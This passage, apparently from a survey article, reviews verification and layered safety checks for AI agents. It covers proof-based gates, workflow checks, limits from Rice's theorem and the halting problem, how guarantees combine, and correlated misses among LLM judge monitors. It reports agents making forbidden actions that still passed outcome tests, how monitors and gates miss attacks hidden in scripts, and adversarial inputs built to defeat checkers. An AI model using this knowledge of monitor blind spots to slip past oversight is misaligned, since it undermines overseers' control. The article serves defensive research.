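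Sistla and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it was given Tether's policy, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%). It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects are not apparent from the command.

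The perfect score calls for some caution because it leaves out two kinds of attack: those that used background processes or databases, which Tether does not yet model, and those that depend on the content of what the agent writes, such as malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require somebody to interpret content. They also refined the shared rules by testing them on benchmark runs, so the figures come from a test suite that was already partly familiar to them.

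Tether would currently do little to help the phone company, because a restoration is a change in a database, and Tether can only block a connection to the database or ask a human about it.

### Proved rules with unproved inputs

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply proof to the code of a gate. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with conditions the function must meet. The system tests the function, and a verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

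$\{C_{pre}\}\ p\ \{C_{post}\}$

This means that if the conditions $C_{pre}$ hold before program p runs, the conditions $C_{post}$ hold when it finishes. For the contract rule, $C_{pre}$ could require two valid dates, and $C_{post}$ could require the answer "deny" whenever the end date is before today's date. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its code.

When the agent is running, another call to a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If that call copies an end date in January 2025 as January 2026, the function will treat the contract as in force, and the line will come back on. The proof still holds, because it covers only what the function does with the dates it receives. A company whose database supplies the date directly can avoid this problem.

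On the Agent Security Bench, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of the four models tested. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged compliance from the same information, also stopped every attack. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler guard.

When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification, so the experiment does not show that the proof caused the drop. The agent completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard responded to a violation by blocking only the suspicious tool call, and 63.3% when VeriGuard also requested a new plan.

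On a benchmark of access rules for web agents, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, and about 9% of its refusals were mistaken. Even with a proof that the function meets its conditions, VeriGuard can miss forbidden actions or refuse permitted ones, because the conditions or the arguments passed to the function may be wrong.

### Every path through a workflow

Some developers fix the order of an agent's steps in advance as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs from four common frameworks and checks them before the agent runs.

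Suppose the phone company's workflow must check the contract before it restores a line. A program can test this by deleting the contract check from the workflow graph and searching forward from the start. If the search still reaches the restoration step, the program can show the developer a path that skips the check. Otherwise, no such path exists. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Xavier and colleagues use this method for human approval steps.

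Agentproof checks a rule about order by turning it into a monitor with a finite number of states, then searching over pairs of one workflow step and one monitor state. A workflow with a loop has infinitely many paths but only finitely many pairs, so the search ends. In tests, the search took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

Of 18 test workflows, 27% had structural defects, such as a branch that never reaches an exit, and 55% lacked a required human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves to test the tool, so these figures don't measure how common such defects are in practice.

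The graph also has to match what the steps do. Agentproof identifies some types of step partly by name, so a step called "human review" that only calls another model might count as human approval. The telecom agent in the benchmark has no fixed workflow because its model may choose any tool at any time, so a graph of that agent always contains a direct path to the resume tool. The company would have to restructure the agent before this kind of proof could succeed.

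*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions to each step, stating what it requires and what it should produce. The restoration might require "contract status known", which the lookup should produce. Lean checks that earlier steps are specified to produce everything a later step requires. The proof assumes that a language model given what a step requires can produce the specified result, so it establishes only that the plan is coherent. A separate check of the trace, partly by another language model, looks for steps that did not produce their specified results.

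For each of two kinds of task, Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed, using five models. The workflows that passed solved 58.3% of difficult software problems, compared with 43.5% for those that failed. On questions about research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. The experiment measured performance rather than safety, and six workflows per task is a small sample. A language model generated the conditions. A manual review found errors in 36 of the 1,460 conditions, none of which changed whether a workflow passed.

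The evidence for AgentVerify, another system that checks agents against temporal rules, is weaker. Dantas and colleagues place it among the 12 studies in their survey with a high risk of bias.

| System | What the proof covers | What it relies on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | A framework's main loop, for any sequence of permitted actions | Every effect passes through the loop | Dafny accepted all proofs for two small workflows |
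| Tether | Seven properties of a 24-rule policy | The translation of system calls into actions | Blocked 344 of 344 attacks within scope, with 4.7% false alarms |
| VeriGuard | A policy function in Python | A language model that fills in the arguments | No successful attacks, the same as a guard without proofs |
| Agentproof | Every path through a workflow graph | The match between the graph and the real steps | Under a second for 5,000 steps |
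| Lean4Agent | The fit between the steps of a workflow | Each model step does its job | Workflows that passed scored 9 to 15 percentage points higher |

### Proving bounds on effects in the world

All these proofs stop at the edge of the software. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to go further and prove limits on the harm an AI system can cause. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the simplest case, with W for the world model, the guarantee has the form

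$P_W(\text{unacceptable effect}) \leq \varepsilon$

Suppose a customer's medical alarm depends on the phone line. A proof about the gate can show that the agent never restores the line once the contract is recorded as ended, but it does not cover what happens to the customer while the line is off. To cover that, the world model would need to include how often records are wrong, how many customers depend on such alarms and how soon they would find another connection. The company could then try to prove that the agent's refusals cause fewer than, say, one missed emergency call per million customer-years. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should choose such limits through public deliberation.

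The paper argues, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The paper uses civil engineering as its model for progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theoretical understanding eventually reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

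The main objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets", so a proof would apply only to a simplified picture of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, for which engineers could verify the onboard software but not the physical landing. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly.

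One commenter replied to Dickson that the basic laws of everyday physics are in fact known. This does not help much, because nobody can use them to calculate how long a customer will go without a phone.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better reply by arguing that a world model can be useful without being exact. The model must include everything that could really happen, but it can also include things that could not. For example, a model might only place a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. If that bound is correct, engineers can use it to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees will not overheat. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a cautious backup when they disagree. Guarantees can also cover a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. The article points out that every approach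 to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that this one at least makes them explicit.

The reply shows that Dickson asks for more than is necessary, but it does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's question, because somebody still has to establish that the model includes everything that matters. Physics and measurement can often establish this for a temperature. People are harder to model, because if the model included everything a customer might do after reading a message, almost every message would be ruled out as potentially harmful. A monitor may also detect the disagreement only after the harm has occurred. The approach therefore seems promising for machines with well-understood physics, but much less so for an agent that affects the world mainly through what people read. According to the article, AI should help build models of more complex settings, but nobody has yet shown this for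 customer service.

### How AI has changed the cost of proofs

For decades, proofs about software were rare because specialists had to write them by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would remove this obstacle, and by 2026 it had done so for small systems. The PocketFlow pipeline used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, including the specification and repairs, which would cost $16 to $34 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

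Language models are well suited to writing these proofs because nobody has to trust them to get the proofs right. If a model makes a mistake in Lean or Dafny, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again. Checking is also fast, so a company can repeat it whenever its framework changes.

Some of the work around a proof still takes considerable effort. A checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving, as the empty list of tool calls in Moon and Varshney's experiment shows, so a person still has to read the theorem. Sistla and colleagues needed repeated attacks to find the faults in their translation of system calls. They also note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux.

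Demand for formal verification may grow as its costs fall. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work by importance. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, and permission frameworks for agents came third.

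## Whether one layer could be enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, however well engineers build it, because the facts that determine whether the agent is safe become available at different times. If they are right, the phone company needs other checks even though a verified gate can refuse every restoration that follows a record of an ended contract.

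### The argument from timing

On their definition, an agent operates safely if its plan is acceptable, if someone has approved it for the situation it is in, and if it carries out the plan without causing harm. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. The argument has three premises:

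1. Someone has to approve the plan before the robot acts. A plan that leaves out the water, or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on, is wrong whatever is happening in the building. The instructions and policies are enough to reject it, and correcting it afterwards may be too late because many physical actions cannot be undone.
2. Whether the situation is an approved one depends on observation. When the robot makes its plan, nobody may know that Room 15 will be closed for a clinical procedure or that the corridor to Room 12 will be dimly lit. A verdict at that point would have to assume the state of the building or forbid almost everything.
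3. Whether execution is safe depends on the movement itself. The force of the robot's arm as it hands over a glass does not exist until the arm moves, and a simulation can only predict it.

A check that runs only during planning therefore misses the closed room, a check that runs only on arrival misses the force of the arm, and a check that starts only once the robot is moving is too late to reject the plan.

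The paper compares two runs with the same instructions and plan to show that the planning check must miss the closed room. Room 15 is free in one run and closed in the other. A check that has only the instructions and the plan must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. The same comparison works for two runs in the same building that differ only in how hard the arm presses. The argument assumes only that such differences sometimes occur.

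Bensalem and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). The paper calls these results consistent with the argument, not proof of it. That is fair, because agents with one badly designed check could produce the same scores.

### What an exact checker needs

The comparison of two runs is an instance of a general result that Huang, who is also a co-author of the three-stage paper, proves separately. Let z be a case, q(z) what the checker observes of it, and f(z) the correct answer. An exact checker is a function h with $f(z) = h(q(z))$ for every z. Such a function exists if and only if, for all cases z and z′,

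$q(z) = q(z') \Rightarrow f(z) = f(z')$

In words, equal observations must always have equal answers.

To prove this, suppose an exact checker h exists. If two cases have the same observation, h receives the same input for both and returns the same answer, so their correct answers are equal. Conversely, suppose cases with the same observation always have the same correct answer. Let h return that answer for each observation. Then h is always correct. This proves that the function exists, but not that any program can compute it.

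The two telecom runs described earlier have identical logs. In the first, the contract has ended, while in the second the customer has renewed it at a shop that has not yet updated the database. A monitor can decide exactly whether the agent restored a line after a record showed an ended contract, because the answer is the same in both runs. The condition fails for the question of whether the contract had really ended, since the answer differs between the runs.

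A checker may also decline to answer, but this helps only in proportion to how often it declines. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, calculate the cost. Suppose that, given this log, the checker approves the restoration with probability a, objects with probability b and abstains with probability r. Approval is wrong in the first run and objection is wrong in the second. Since $a + b = 1 - r$,

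$\max(a, b) \geq \frac{1-r}{2}$

A checker that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two runs.

The remedy is a new observation. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) read the database at the moment of the tool call instead of relying on an earlier lookup. If the shop's update arrives between the lookup and the call, such a gate can tell the two runs apart. If the update is still missing, it can't. (These gates also let a call through if the gate itself crashes, so they would not support an exact claim.)

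Behera and Payal tested monitoring outcomes after deployment by simulating 272 pairs of deployments with identical audit records but opposite outcomes. After 20,000 attempted observations, a monitor that counted harmful outcomes in each group of users met their standard for telling the deployments apart in every pair. In a harder test, which varied the size of the difference, the rarity of the affected group and the share of missing data, it did so reliably in only 4 of 18 settings. Such a monitor also provides evidence of harm only after some users have been harmed.

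The same limit applies to groups of agents. A lemma in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) implies that a monitor that observes only who contacted whom cannot always determine whether the work an agent reports actually happened.

### One component with three checks

The robot accumulates information over a run. It still has its instructions when it reaches Room 15, and it has both the instructions and its observations when its arm moves. A single program could therefore check the plan at the start, the room on arrival and the force during the handover.

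Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this objection. They count such a program as a three-layer architecture with hidden internal boundaries, so their result supports checking at three times but not building three separate components. Counting this way also makes the claim that one layer is never enough nearly true by definition, because any single component that did the whole job would count as three layers.

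They still prefer visible boundaries, because an auditor can test each stage separately and estimate how often it fails. Contracts between the stages require those estimates. This is a good practical reason, since the phone company could change its contract check and retest only that part. But the reason concerns auditing and does not follow from the timing of information.

The first premise is also stronger than its justification supports. If some actions are irreversible, a check has to come before the first of them, but the premise requires approval before the robot observes anything. A robot that looked down the corridor before its plan was approved would usually have harmed nobody. The telecom agent could hardly meet this requirement, because it develops its plan as lookups return and has no complete plan to approve at the start. A gate just before the resume call that applies both the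 policy and the contract record is still early enough. Earlier approval matters when the observation is itself sensitive, such as opening a customer's private file.

The boundary between the second and third stages is also blurred. Bensalem and colleagues want a fixed verdict on the situation before the robot moves, so that its controller can rely on that verdict. But a corridor can become unsafe after the robot enters it, and their operational layer keeps checking during execution.

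### The third stage in a digital system

A phone agent has no arm, and its restoration rule doesn't need a separate third stage. The company can set the policy in advance and leave the rest to a check at the time of the call, as long as the database performs the check and the restoration as one indivisible operation.

When checking and acting are separate steps, the situation can change between them. *EnvOS* (2026) audits computer-operating agents in digital environments that change mid-task, where an agent may act on a value that is out of date. This calls for repeating the check immediately before the action, but it is the same check with newer information.

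A digital agent does need a third stage when an action takes time and can be stopped partway. Suppose the phone company's agent is texting 50,000 customers about a local outage. The message and the mailing list passed every check beforehand, but replies to the first thousand texts show that many recipients live in another region. Only a check during the sending can stop the rest. The texts already sent can't be recalled, so a digital action can be as irreversible as the robot's.

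Developers should also make some decisions, such as which tools to give an agent, before any of the three stages. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that runtime filtering usually cannot make an agent safe if its developers have given it too many tools. For example, an agent that answers billing questions probably shouldn't have a tool for texting 50,000 people.

### From three stages to five kinds of evidence

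The three-stage argument does not support the division into five layers of evidence, because it concerns when a check can happen and the layers are divided by where the evidence comes from. A trace monitor can work during both the second and third stages, and the specification matters at all three.

Huang's condition offers better support, because each of the five sources can distinguish cases that look the same without it:

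| Source of evidence | Two cases that may look the same without it |
|---|---|
| Specified intent | The same restoration at two companies, only one of which forbids it |
| Model internals | Two agents make the same forbidden call, one after losing track of the contract date and the other after disregarding it |
| Runtime behaviour | Two runs end with a transfer to a colleague, one of them after a forbidden restoration |
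| Communication | Two mail agents send the same text, one based on a public notice and the other on a private file |
| Formal proof | Two gates pass the same thousand tests, but one mishandles contracts that end on 29 February |

Model internals and proofs fit this pattern less well than the other sources. Someone with the model and its input could compute the activations, and a gate's code already determines what the gate does with 29 February, so a probe or a proof makes existing information usable rather than adding to it. Huang's condition also doesn't require exactly five sources. The company could count database changes separately from tool calls, or add customer complaints as a sixth source.

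Huang's experiment shows that methods can complement each other within one layer. Of the 456 telecom runs, 95 were flagged only by the rule checker, 7 only by the benchmark's own scoring, 6 only by a warning monitor, and 5 only by a check on whether the agent's claims and purchases were supported by what it had read. All four methods used evidence about runtime behaviour, so the result supports using several methods but does not show a need for several layers.

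### Jilk's argument against certainty

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, raises the more general objection that no arrangement of checks can guarantee that a general-purpose agent will behave well. In his model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action based on the history so far and then receives an input. A behavioural standard is a set G of good histories.

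Suppose a program can check whether a history is good, the standard forbids something, and the agent always has some action that is good whatever input comes next. (Jilk states slightly weaker conditions, but his proof needs these.) Then some programs always meet the standard and others do not. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others don't. So no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it always meets the standard.

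*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying safety to an agent's tools. For example, an agent might run a harmless program and take a dangerous action if the program ever finishes. To predict whether the agent is safe, a checker must predict whether the program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

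*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026, when the paper was written. A checker can read every line of this program and still be unable to determine whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle calls this obstacle "computational, not informational". The obstacle with the out-of-date contract record is informational, since no amount of computing power will reveal a renewal that nobody has entered.

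Jilk also argues that proponents of layered designs mistake intentions for outcomes. He considers robots in which engineers verify a logical decision-making component surrounded by less structured software for perception and movement. In an extreme case, the component outputs only "good" or "bad", and engineers could easily prove that it always outputs "good" while the rest of the robot did anything. Verifying a realistic component would show more than this, but there is a related problem. The rule "never kill a human" needs either a list of ways to kill, which will never be complete, or a definition of causing a death, which is no easier. Verifying outcomes directly would require a complete model of the physical world and the people in it, which Jilk considers futile.

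This objection has less force against a gate on an agent's final actions. Jilk himself proposes such a gate, a "deontological governor" that receives the history and the proposed action, and passes the action on only if it conforms to the rules. He expects it to be much easier to verify than the agent, and it does not have to change when the agent learns. Proofs about the agent framework use the same strategy. But Jilk's point about outcomes still stands, because a verified gate determines which calls reach the database but not what then happens to the customer. The care robot's second check has a similar limit because it relies on an estimate of the situation, and two different corridors can produce the same sensor readings.

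### What restricted claims give up

Jilk accepts that verification can be useful in narrow domains and can give some confidence, though not certainty. The restoration rule is a narrow case. One gate is enough for it if every relevant call goes through the gate and the rule concerns recorded contracts.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, identifies which rules a gate on tool calls can enforce without blocking an agent that complies. Every breach must happen at a definite step, and the gate must detect that step from the history and from reliable answers to any factual questions in the rule. Such a gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers, but not "every payment is eventually confirmed", which, like the rule about diagnostics after repairs, requires something to happen later. A system that could hold payments back until confirmation could enforce the payment rule. The gate can enforce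 a rule against emailing personal data only if something can reliably detect personal data.

Restricting an agent's actions also makes it less flexible. Franco and Gershenson prove that a list of approved tools does not solve the problem if it includes a general code interpreter, since the agent can pass a dangerous program to the interpreter as data. The company can instead accept only programs it can show to be safe, as the eBPF verifier does for extensions to an operating system's kernel. But Pérez-Acle proves that any such checkable list, if it contains no unsafe programs, leaves out infinitely many safe ones. Some useful checks avoid this problem because they concern a program's text rather than its behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem does not cover such structural properties. For example,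 a program can check whether the resume command appears in only one place in the framework's code.

Another restriction is to check only finite runs. A monitor can always finish reading a completed trace, but its verdict does not cover the next run. Limits on running time and memory also make prediction possible in principle, because a deterministic agent must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. The cost can be enormous. If the agent's context holds L entries, each with B + 1 possible values, Franco and Gershenson show that a tester who can only observe the agent's responses may have to try

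$(B+1)^L + L - 1$

contexts. For ten entries with 100 possible values each, this is more than $10^{20}$. They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method is fast in every case even if it can read the agent's full description.

These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those whose safety could be settled. The difficulty arises mainly with programs designed to defeat the checker. The result is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about an agent trying to get past a gate.

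The company could also claim a probability instead of certainty, for instance that at most one conversation in a thousand contains a breach. Such a claim allows some breaches, and whether it holds depends on who the customers are. Franco and Gershenson imagine a prompt of 100,000 seemingly random characters that makes an agent extremely dangerous. Ordinary customers would never type it, so it would barely affect the estimate, but an attacker might search for it. Franco and Gershenson consider measuring safety by how hard a dangerous input is to construct, which would account for attackers. However, the number of inputs to check grows exponentially with the level of safety claimed.

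## How guarantees combine and when layers fail together

To find out how often the whole system works, the phone company needs to know how often each of its checks works and how the job is divided among them.

Some checks cover different properties, and all of them have to hold. Before an agent restores a line, the caller must own the account, the contract record must be current, and the contract must be in force. A perfect gate on the contract date won't stop an impostor. Other checks are redundant because they guard against the same bad action. If a rule-based gate and a language model both review every resume call, a forbidden restoration gets through only when both miss it.

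Overlapping failures have opposite effects in these two arrangements. When every check has to hold, a single failure spoils a conversation, so it helps if the failures fall in the same few conversations. With redundant checks, overlapping failures let the bad action through. (Research on redundant checks calls each one a "layer", meaning a component such as a gate or a model that judges actions.)

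### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract is a promise that a component delivers a stated property whenever a stated assumption holds. When checks depend on one another, engineers can write the contracts so that each guarantee supplies the next assumption:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The personal details on file are correct | The open account belongs to the caller |
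| Contract lookup | The account is the right one | The returned end date is the line's current one |
| Gate | The end date is current | The line comes back on only if the contract is in force |

The company can then replace the identity check without re-examining the gate's logic, as long as the new check gives the same guarantee. No component supports the first assumption, so somebody has to justify it from outside the chain.

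Bensalem and colleagues use contracts to link the three stages of their care robot. The first stage guarantees a plan that visits only authorised rooms. The second assumes such a plan and guarantees that the robot moves only in approved conditions and below a speed limit. The third relies on those conditions to guarantee that the robot doesn't collide with anyone. Each stage can use its own methods, because the contracts cover only what passes between stages.

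An ordinary contract gives no guarantee once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small departure from the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. Such contracts require a way to measure the departure. This is easy for speed or time, but nobody yet has a suitable measure for the meaning of a plan.

Contracts for single agents already work in software. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which expresses rules about tool calls as contracts and turns each contract into a small automaton that checks the calls. The paper leaves combining contracts across several agents to future work.

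### The chance that every guarantee holds

Suppose the identity check's guarantee holds in 99% of conversations, the lookup's in 98% and the gate's in 97%. In 1,000 conversations, they fail 10, 20 and 30 times. At worst, no two failures fall in the same conversation, and 60 conversations are affected. All three guarantees therefore hold in at least 94% of conversations, however the failures are related. For three guarantees with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the general rule is

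$P(\text{all hold}) \geq p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$

At best, the 30 conversations in which the gate fails include all the other failures, and all three guarantees hold in 97% of conversations. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 94.1%. The guaranteed minimum is 94%, so the company gains almost nothing by assuming independence. The difference is larger with weaker components. Three guarantees that each hold 70% of the time would all hold about 34% of the time if independent, but the guaranteed minimum is only 10%.

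The chain rule of probability gives the exact figure:

$P(\text{all hold}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2)$

The second factor is the probability that the second guarantee holds in conversations where the first one does, and the third factor counts only conversations where both earlier guarantees hold. Suppose the company examines 1,000 conversations. The identity guarantee holds in 990, the lookup's also holds in 975 of those, and the gate's also holds in 955 of those. The result is

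$\frac{990}{1000} \times \frac{975}{990} \times \frac{955}{975} = 0.955$

This calculation suits contracts because each contract's guarantee applies only when its assumption holds. It requires data on all three guarantees from the same conversations. A company that has tested each component separately knows only the overall rates, so it can only rely on the 94% minimum.

The probability that all components hold can never exceed that of the weakest one. In Bensalem and colleagues' robot example, the three stages hold with illustrative probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, so the probability that all three hold is at least 77%. If worn sensors reduce the second stage to 75%, this minimum falls to 62%. Raising the other two stages to 99% then brings it back only to 73%.

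They also propose a tighter minimum that adds the rates at which pairs of stages fail together. This formula actually gives an upper limit, because it omits the correction for cases in which all three stages fail. In their example it gives 83.0%, whereas the exact calculation gives 82.6%. Their chain-rule figure for the same robot is 85.7%. The chain rule is also exact, so the two exact results should agree, and the illustrative inputs must contradict each other. A company could also end up with contradictory inputs if it takes them from different tests.

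In practice, rates are uncertain, and the uncertainty adds up too. Huang proves that upper bounds on the risk of breaking each of several rules can be added without assuming independence, but the chances that the bounds are wrong must also be added. If bounds of 1%, 2% and 3% each hold with 95% confidence, the combined bound is 6% with at least 85% confidence. To get 95% overall, the company could establish each bound with about 98.3% confidence. An exact claim adds zero to the sum, provided its assumptions hold, but a test suite that finds no violations gives no bound to add.

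After a change of model, the contracts can stay the same, but the company has to measure the rates again.

### Violations that pass the outcome test

Developers often measure how many tasks end badly, and it is tempting to treat that figure as a limit on misconduct. Let F be the event that a conversation fails the outcome test and V the event that the agent breaks a rule. Every violation occurs either in a conversation that fails the test or in one that passes it, so

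$P(V) \leq P(F) + P(V \text{ and not } F)$

Huang calls the last term the missing compliance term. Suppose the company has shown with 95% confidence that at most 1% of conversations fail the outcome test. This result alone does not limit the violation rate, since a test that passes every conversation has a failure rate of zero even if the agent always breaks a rule. If an audit also shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 2% of conversations contain a violation and still pass, the company can claim a violation rate of at most 3% with at least 90% confidence.

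The benchmark gave full marks to 22 of the 30 telecom runs that included a forbidden restoration. Finding these violations required checking the passing runs against the contract rule, because repeating the outcome test or predicting its results more accurately would not have revealed them.

However, the sum can be far higher than the actual violation rate. In the telecom collection, 231 of 456 runs failed the outcome test and 22 passed despite a forbidden restoration, so the sum is 55%, but the agent broke the contract rule in only 6.6% of runs. Counting violations directly is better when a program can check every run. The sum is more useful when bad outcomes are rare and audits are expensive, because auditors then need to examine only a sample of the conversations that passed.

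### When two checks review the same action

In the Swiss cheese model, if redundant checks fail independently, the chance that they all miss a problem is the product of their individual miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the opposite extreme, where ten protections each fail 10% of the time and always in the same cases. All ten then fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

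Most real stacks lie somewhere between these extremes. For two checks that miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of bad actions, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation

$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$

where φ is the correlation between the misses. Multiplication is correct only when φ is zero.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agent actions fail together. It used 1,119 labelled actions: 560 that should be blocked, 379 that should be allowed and 180 that should trigger a warning. Of the five layers tested, one was a set of 174 text patterns and four were language models used as judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5). An older version, Opus 4.8, processed nearly half of the Opus requests. For each proposed action, each layer returned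 "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which refers the action to a human. On the 560 actions that should be blocked, Yang counted "allow" and "warn" as misses.

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1.1%, or about 6 actions, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rule layer missed 13.4%, more than either model, but pairing it with Opus left fewer actions undetected than pairing Haiku with Opus. The rules and Opus both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

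To compare such pairs, Yang calculates an effective number of layers:

$n = \frac{\ln(\text{joint miss rate})}{\ln(\text{geometric mean miss rate})}$

The geometric mean of two miss rates is $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. If n independent layers each missed a share g of bad actions, they would together miss $g^n$, and the formula solves for n. The two pairs give

$n_{\text{Haiku, Opus}} = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} \approx 1.3 \qquad n_{\text{rules, Opus}} = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx 2.1$

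Adding Haiku to Opus was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer, while adding the rules was worth a whole one.

| Stack | Actions all members missed | Effective layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 1.16–1.49 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 1.08–1.36 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 1.47 | 1.29–1.67 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 1.64–2.30 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 1.72–2.48 |
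| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 2.13 | 1.81–2.51 |

A value above 2 means that a pair missed fewer actions together than expected if the two missed actions independently, which can easily happen by chance with so few joint misses.

The measure can mislead when the miss rates differ widely. If one layer misses 50% of bad actions, another misses 10%, and the first misses everything the second misses, the first layer contributes nothing, but the formula still gives 1.54. Yang therefore reports this floor, the value the formula would give if one layer added nothing, next to each result. For the pairs in the table, the floor is between 1.00 and 1.12, so unequal miss rates do not explain the contrast between rules and judges.

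Results also depend on what happens to actions marked "review". GPT-5.5 marked 47 of the 560 actions this way. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a human stops all 47, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them. When actions marked "review" count as misses, pairs of judges have 1.22 to 1.44 effective layers, and pairs that combine rules with a judge have 1.86 to 2.09. Changing how these actions are counted reversed five of the study's other conclusions, so a company without human reviewers should count them as misses.

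Buying judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 effective layers on the stricter count. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern in a different task, in which nine models from seven families voted on how two sentences relate. With k judges and an average correlation $\bar\varphi$ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

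$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more such judges could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. These votes are not comparable with Yang's layers, because a majority has to agree on an answer, whereas any single gate can block an action.

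Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges, but did not establish that their errors are independent. Yang set a standard for independence before collecting new verdicts from the three Claude judges, and none of the four pairs met it, mostly because too few cases were missed by both layers in a pair. On 558 risky shell scripts from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and those of pairs of judges were closer to complete overlap.

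### What another layer adds

Developers usually report how accurate a gate is on its own. Yang also measured what each layer adds to a stack. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the bad actions that all three missed but the new layer caught. The totals below cover all four sets and count referrals as misses.

| Added layer | Missed alone | New catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
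| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer is about as accurate as a fourth judge, but it added almost four times as many catches. If referrals count as catches, the gap narrows to 31 for the rules and 21 for the judge, partly because this includes the actions GPT-5.5 referred to a human.

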